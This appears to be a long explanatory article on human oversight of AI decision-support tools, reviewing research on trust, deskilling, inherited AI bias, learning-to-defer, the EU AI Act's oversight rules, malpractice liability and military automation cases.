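Trust can recover slowly even when people weigh the evidence sensibly. Suppose a user thinks a tool's accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 70%. A mistake is six times as likely if the accuracy is 70% (30% against 5%), but a right answer is only 1.36 times as likely if it is 95% (95% against 70%). It therefore takes about six right answers to offset one mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose only once after seeing the algorithm's errors, so their experiments don't show how quickly confidence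 returns.

At work, the outcomes people need to learn from may arrive late. In the AI group of the Swedish mammography trial, about 1.5 women per 1,000 had a cancer that was found between screenings. A radiologist who read 5,000 scans a year would have about eight such cases, spread over the following two years. The radiologist would learn from them only if someone reported them back.

People get no feedback on some decisions. A bail judge can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem), so she could spend years on the bench without learning whether she was right to jail people whom the tool would have released. Even complete and immediate feedback may not be enough, since the physicians treating an invented disease still believed the AI's worthless labels after seeing 60 outcomes.

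### When an update undoes what users have learned

A more accurate version of a tool can make its users' decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it for them.

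In an experiment run as an online game, players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

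Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some players. Those players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. If it introduced new ones, they earned less than players whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn the pattern of mistakes again.

The game's payoffs show how large the loss could be. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects the old AI gets wrong, and the new AI gets 15 wrong, all among the other 80.

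| | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Old AI, player knows its mistakes | $3.20 |
| New AI, player keeps the old habits | $0.20 |
| New AI, player accepts everything | $1.00 |
| New AI, player has learned its mistakes | $3.40 |

A newcomer who accepted everything would do better than the experienced player who kept the old habits. The update would pay off slowly, because the player would lose $3.00 for every 100 objects played with the old habits and would need 1,500 objects at the new rate to earn it back.

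Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates introduce new mistakes. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were more accurate, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the earlier models' right answers. Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right, so the researchers added a penalty for new mistakes:

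$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on all cases} + \lambda \times \text{loss on cases the old version got right}$$

A larger λ produces fewer new mistakes. Accuracy falls only slightly at first, but it can fall much more when an update avoids nearly all new mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to each user.

The harm to users' decisions appeared in a game where players received feedback after every object. A doctor who learns outcomes months later, or never, would probably take longer to notice that the pattern of mistakes had changed.

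### Why supervising automation takes practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the practice people need to supervise it. She was writing about industrial plants, where an automatic system runs the process and an operator takes over if it fails. The operator then needs the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can change a setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice tends to overshoot and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only watches the system may gradually come to perform like a novice.

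The operator also has to take over at the hardest moments. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of the argument, points out that something has probably already gone wrong by then and the operator may have little time to understand it. Operators therefore need at least as much skill as before but get less practice. Those who start work after the automation arrives may never have run the process by hand.

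People using decision support usually still see every case, so how much practice they lose depends on how they use the tool. A caseworker who assesses each application before looking at the recommendation keeps practising, but one who reads the recommendation first and looks for obvious faults may get little practice.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors became worse at finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies by the same 19 doctors from about three months before and three months after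 the tool was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the tool, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. But this was an observational study with no group of doctors who never used AI, so the fall could have other causes:

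- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. More of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the groups could have differed in other ways.
- **More work.** Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors were rushing.
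- **Time of year.** The first period began in September and the second ended in March. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations.

The rate with the tool on, 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both later rates, as could a loss of skill or attention that the AI only partly offset. The study's results are consistent with either explanation.

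If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of the later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

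The fall may also have mattered less for patients than it appears, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063). Advanced adenomas are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest change.

### Contrary evidence from Norway

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

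| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before AI, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, lies outside that range, but its range includes falls as small as 11%, so a modest loss is consistent with both studies.

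The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not measurably benefit from the tool, and may not have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure leaves out small polyps, which the Polish doctors may have been missing.

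Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no comparison group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the tool. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), which has the same problem. In that study, detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced.

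Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn to work without automation applies most to trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas while they used it. The meta-analysis leaves open whether doctors who train with AI perform as well without it.

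### Making the tool's mistakes without the tool

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. A simple rule, such as "positive if most cells are dark", gave the answer. Some participants also saw an AI's suggestion, which was always wrong for images with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often people misclassified those images in the two experiments that had a second phase.

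| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 199 people: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Same experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment with 197 people: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Same experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had never used the AI rarely got these images wrong, so the task was not the problem. Practising alone first did not protect people once they started using the AI. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either, since 81% of participants in the second of these experiments had done so. People who had used the AI also leaned towards its mistake when they later saw images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer.

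Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The second phase immediately followed the first, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

Warnings somewhat reduce how much of an AI's bias people absorb. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, people absorbed less of the bias when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes than those who worked without AI.

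### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI and back to other people. First, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

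The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If 53% of answers are "sad" and nothing in the images predicts which ones, always choosing "sad" gives the most matches. When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers with the same slight lean, it always chose "sad".

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

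The same process can improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own first answers from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People felt that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one did, although the measured influence was about equal.

These results complicate experiments that treat a person's first answer as a measure of the human alone, because after many cases with the same tool, that answer may already reflect the tool's influence. Two colleagues who have used the same tool for years may also share some of its mistakes, which would make a second opinion less useful even if neither sees the tool's advice on the case.

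The participants in these experiments were students and people recruited online. There is much less evidence from working professionals. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a clinician at the Toronto children's hospital who began to anticipate an AI model's predictions about children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The hospital was testing the model silently, so its predictions were not supposed to affect care. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

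The hospital considers this change beneficial because it spared some children an unpleasant test. But the evidence comes from a single clinician with no comparison group, and her practice might have changed even without the model.

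## Who should have the final say, and can rules make human oversight work?

The final say should usually go to the person or the tool, whichever is more likely to be right about the case, as long as someone can still hear an objection and answer for the result. Rules that put a person in charge help only if that person can recognise the tool's mistakes and has the time, authority and incentive to correct them.

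An organisation can divide decisions in four ways.

| Who decides | Suits work where | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The person, with the tool's advice | The person often knows important facts that the tool lacks | People follow bad advice or reject good advice |
| The AI | The AI is more accurate on nearly every kind of case, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Nobody notices unusual mistakes |
| The AI in some cases, the person in others | Each is better at a recognisable kind of case | Cases go to the wrong one |
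| Each does part of every case | The parts of the job need different skills | A mistake in one part carries over into the next |

The AI that sorted Swedish mammograms did a mild version of the third, since it determined how many radiologists would read each scan. The October 2026 meta-analysis linked dividing the work to better results, but the evidence was weak.

### How deferral works

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the AI and others to a person, so that each case has one decision-maker. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the simplest version, in which a model scores each case from 0 to 1. Scores below a lower threshold become a "no", scores above an upper threshold become a "yes", and a person decides the cases in between.

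Suppose an AI and a caseworker could each judge the same 1,000 applications.

| | Cases | AI right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is confident | 800 | 776 | 720 |
| AI is unsure | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 896 | 880 |

If the AI decides the first 800 and the caseworker the other 200, they get 936 right, more than either would alone. The caseworker also has only a fifth of the work.

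But deferring uncertain cases to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to get them right. If the caseworker would get only 110 of the 200 uncertain cases right, deferral would produce 886 right answers, ten fewer than the AI alone. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should keep those cases.

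They therefore distinguish *learning to reject*, in which the model pays a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, from *learning to defer*, in which the penalty depends on how likely the person is to get that case wrong. The best rule, if the only aim is accuracy, is to send a case to the person when:

$$\Pr(\text{person is right} \mid \text{case}) \geq \Pr(\text{AI is right} \mid \text{case})$$

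Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to follow this rule:

1. Collect past cases with the right answer and the answer a person gave.
2. Give the classifier one more possible output, "defer", alongside the ordinary answers.
3. During training, reward the right answer in every case, and also reward "defer" in the cases that the person got right.
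4. For a new case, send it to the person if "defer" scores at least as high as every ordinary answer.

They tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using a simulated person whose answers were drawn from those real people had given for each photograph. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. With deferral, the classifier classified 52% of the photographs itself, getting 99.2% of them right, and left the rest to the simulated person. Their combined accuracy was 96.3%. A simpler method, which estimated the classifier's and the person's confidence separately, reached 95.1%, no better than the simulated person alone.

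These figures imply that the simulated person was right on about 93% of the photographs it received and would have been right on about 97% of those the classifier kept. A manager who tracked only the person's accuracy would see it fall from 95% to 93% after deferral began, even though the person was as good as before and had harder cases.

### What deferral needs

The system needs good estimates of the person's and the AI's errors, and these estimates can go out of date. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most methods assume a person's accuracy stays the same. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A rule based on average accuracy could send a tired radiologist cases that the AI would handle better.

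Mou and colleagues' system uses a person's recent record to decide whether to send them the next case. It outperformed standard deferral in simulations, but in practice it can learn only from cases that it sent to the person and that someone later verified. In cancer screening, that verification may come two years later, too late for the system to detect that a radiologist was tired.

Deferral can also make it harder for people to stay competent. They see only the difficult cases, so they lose practice on ordinary ones and may forget what an ordinary case looks like. Nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, of which there are 24 among the 800 cases in the example above. Sending the caseworker a random 5% of the 800 would provide some practice and a check on the AI, but those 40 cases would contain only about one mistake. An organisation would need many months of these checks to notice that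 the AI had become worse.

A human-AI team can also be less fair than either of its members. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. The classifier flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated moderator. When the simpler confidence method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, which testing the two separately would not have revealed.

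Deferral can reduce unfairness too. In Madras and colleagues' simulations, the model could send fewer cases from one group to a decision-maker biased against that group. But whether someone gets a human decision would then depend partly on their group, which may be hard to justify even if it makes outcomes fairer.

### Advice designed around its user

Even when a person must make every decision, a designer can choose advice based on how it will affect that person. The most accurate advice is not always the most useful, because people sometimes already know the answer and ignore the advice.

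In an experiment reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the applicants for engineering were good workers, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. The best possible strategy using only the job, or only the personality type, was right 76% of the time.

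The ordinary "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring every type except A, because at least half of the applicants in each of the other types were good. But type E reached that share because of its engineers, whom participants could recognise without help. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, so it recommended rejecting type E as well as type A.

| | Right decisions |
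|---|---|
| No advice | 69.5% |
| Predictive advice | 76.2% |
| Complementary advice | 81.6% |
| Predictive advice, given only in some cases | 78.8% |
| Complementary advice, given only in some cases | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm helped more than the predictive one because participants mostly overrode it for engineers and often followed it for everyone else. If they had followed every recommendation, it could not have done better than the predictive one. Participants departed from its advice 26% of the time, compared with 20% for the predictive algorithm, so a company that judged the tools by how often managers agreed with them would have chosen the less helpful one.

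This approach depends on predicting what users will do. A new manager who followed every complementary recommendation would turn away good engineers of type E. The participants also had unusually good information, since they could see how the algorithm worked and how many applicants of each kind were good. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefit was clearer among those who got none wrong.

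Most organisations have records of what people decided without a tool, but not of how they would respond to one. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest using these records to find where people tend to make mistakes, and concentrating the tool's advice there.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include many in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

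- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

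For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because independent judgements can catch different mistakes, whereas the two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator did no better than individuals.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

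Article 14 requires the conditions for good oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn users about automation bias and supply an override button, and the users might still miss most errors. In the flight experiments, telling students to verify every instruction had no significant effect.

### Does human oversight give false reassurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. They assume that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. As a result, they also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a person involved makes the algorithm seem safe. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on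 a front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The field evidence supports part of this argument. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than the algorithm, and Kenyan clinicians often failed to act on sound advice. But Wisconsin's judges did better than their risk tool would have alone, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was faulty. People's ability to oversee a tool therefore varies by setting, which is a reason to test that ability in each one.

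An agency can run such a test before deployment, but it has to be large. If reviewers catch about 80% of a tool's mistakes, the agency would need to observe them facing about 60 mistakes to estimate that rate within about 10 percentage points. That means 1,200 cases if the tool is wrong 5% of the time and 6,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Planting extra mistakes makes the test shorter but less realistic, because reviewers may become more alert or more trusting than they would be at work. The test also has to count correct advice that reviewers reject. A software update may make the results obsolete.

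Human oversight can serve purposes other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may need to explain a fact that never entered the record, hear the reasons for the decision and reach an official who can reverse it. A person also has to be responsible for the decision. Human reviewers can meet these needs even if they are no more accurate than the algorithm.

This reply holds only if the official can change the result in practice. An official who has two minutes per case, or needs a supervisor's permission for every override, may do little more than sign off. The reply also doesn't show that a person has to make every decision, because an agency could let an algorithm decide and give people a right of appeal.

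However, appeals leave many mistakes in place. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 200 people, 30% of them appeal, and officials correct 90% of those cases. Only 54 of the 200 get the right result. People who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. An agency that relies on appeals would still need to check a random sample of decisions.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Holding people accountable for the quality of their decisions can reduce automation bias. In another version of the flight experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

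Mosier and colleagues found less encouraging results with professional pilots. In the simulated flight with the false engine-fire message, telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. Professionals already expect to answer for their work, so another reminder may add little.

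Accountability can also encourage people to defer to advice if they expect more blame for rejecting it than for following it. In Kentucky, the recommendation against money bail seems to have protected judges who followed it from blame, and experiments suggest that doctors face similar pressure to follow advice.

### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Research that Bettelheim reported in November 2026 suggests that a radiologist who misses something an AI has found is more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows how often they sided against the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's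 *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; jurors knew that 1% of its all-clears were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors knew that half of its alarms were false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, so the differences came from what the jurors knew about the AI. Bernstein suggests, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that people tend to assume AI is always right until they learn its error rates. This fits the last row, because a false-alarm rate of 50% gives the radiologist good reason to have doubted the AI. The 1% figure may have helped for a different reason, since a bleed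 that such a reliable tool also missed must have been hard to see.

An AI's alarm could change medical decisions by raising a doctor's legal risk. Suppose a radiologist orders follow-up scans only because she fears being sued, and does so when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. If the alarm raises her chance of losing a suit over a missed bleed from 56.3% to 72.9%, her cut-off falls to about 1.5%. She would then order more scans even if the alarm gave her no new information about the patient. Bernstein worries about this kind of *defensive medicine*, which can raise costs and make patients anxious.

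### Does the law reward deference?

An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treating ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including doctors. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts rather than juries.

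The table compares doctors who gave the same treatment, either with the AI's support or against its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Standard dose: AI agreed / disagreed | High dose: AI agreed / disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 / 4.55 | 5.09 / 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |
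| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

Every comparison favoured the doctor who had the AI's support, although two of the differences, among German adults for the high dose and among German doctors for the standard dose, could be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's support added 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. The drop may not reflect a change in attitudes, because the samples came from different survey companies.

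Part of the penalty may come from hindsight. In the experiments, the treatment always harmed the patient, so a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice seemed to have ignored a correct warning. Jurors might have judged a doctor just as harshly for ignoring a colleague, but the experiments had no human adviser for comparison. They also left out lawyers, expert witnesses and discussion among jurors.

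*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a "double bind" under American law, in which doctors are responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful AI advice. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) raised the concern that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence.

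The amount of liability may affect whether doctors use AI too little or too much. In the mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate because they worry about being sued. When liability is large, the AI's developer invests more in accuracy, and doctors may then use the AI too much.

Changing the way radiologists work may reduce the pressure to defer to AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. However, reading each scan twice takes more time, and the radiologist in this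 case still missed the bleed.

Reading the scan first without the AI also leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgement. But one of the ten interviewed physicians worried that a record of accepting or rejecting AI advice could affect their liability, so doctors may resist keeping the records that would show whether oversight works.

Another option, proposed by the American Medical Association, is to divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The association represents doctors, who would benefit from this change. Still, a developer can reduce an AI's false alarms and a hospital can give its staff time to check them, while an individual radiologist can do little about either.

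### The Patriot and AEGIS missile systems

The US Army and Navy use similar automation in very different ways. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide missiles to intercept them. Both have a mode in which a person chooses whether to fire, and another in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's AEGIS |
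|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic mode by default, because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide | Several sailors help identify each target, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills instead of judgement | Warns that identification equipment may fail and makes the crew responsible |
| Failure | In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people |

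The Patriot missile system's failures included operators relying on it too much. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and an operator approved an attack on a misidentified target. The operators had the final say, but they had learned from their training and the system's earlier success to react quickly and trust it.

The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake. AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack.

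The comparison shows that giving a person the final say can fail in both directions, but it is weaker evidence that doctrine and training caused the failures. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster. The two systems also faced different threats, and a few famous accidents cannot show which approach leads to fewer mistakes overall.

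Aircraft makers also differ on who should have the final say. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from making certain dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing traditionally warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches can be safe if design, training and operations all follow them consistently.

Boeing departed from its approach when it added new software to the 737 Max. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well. When the software activated wrongly, they did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed they would.
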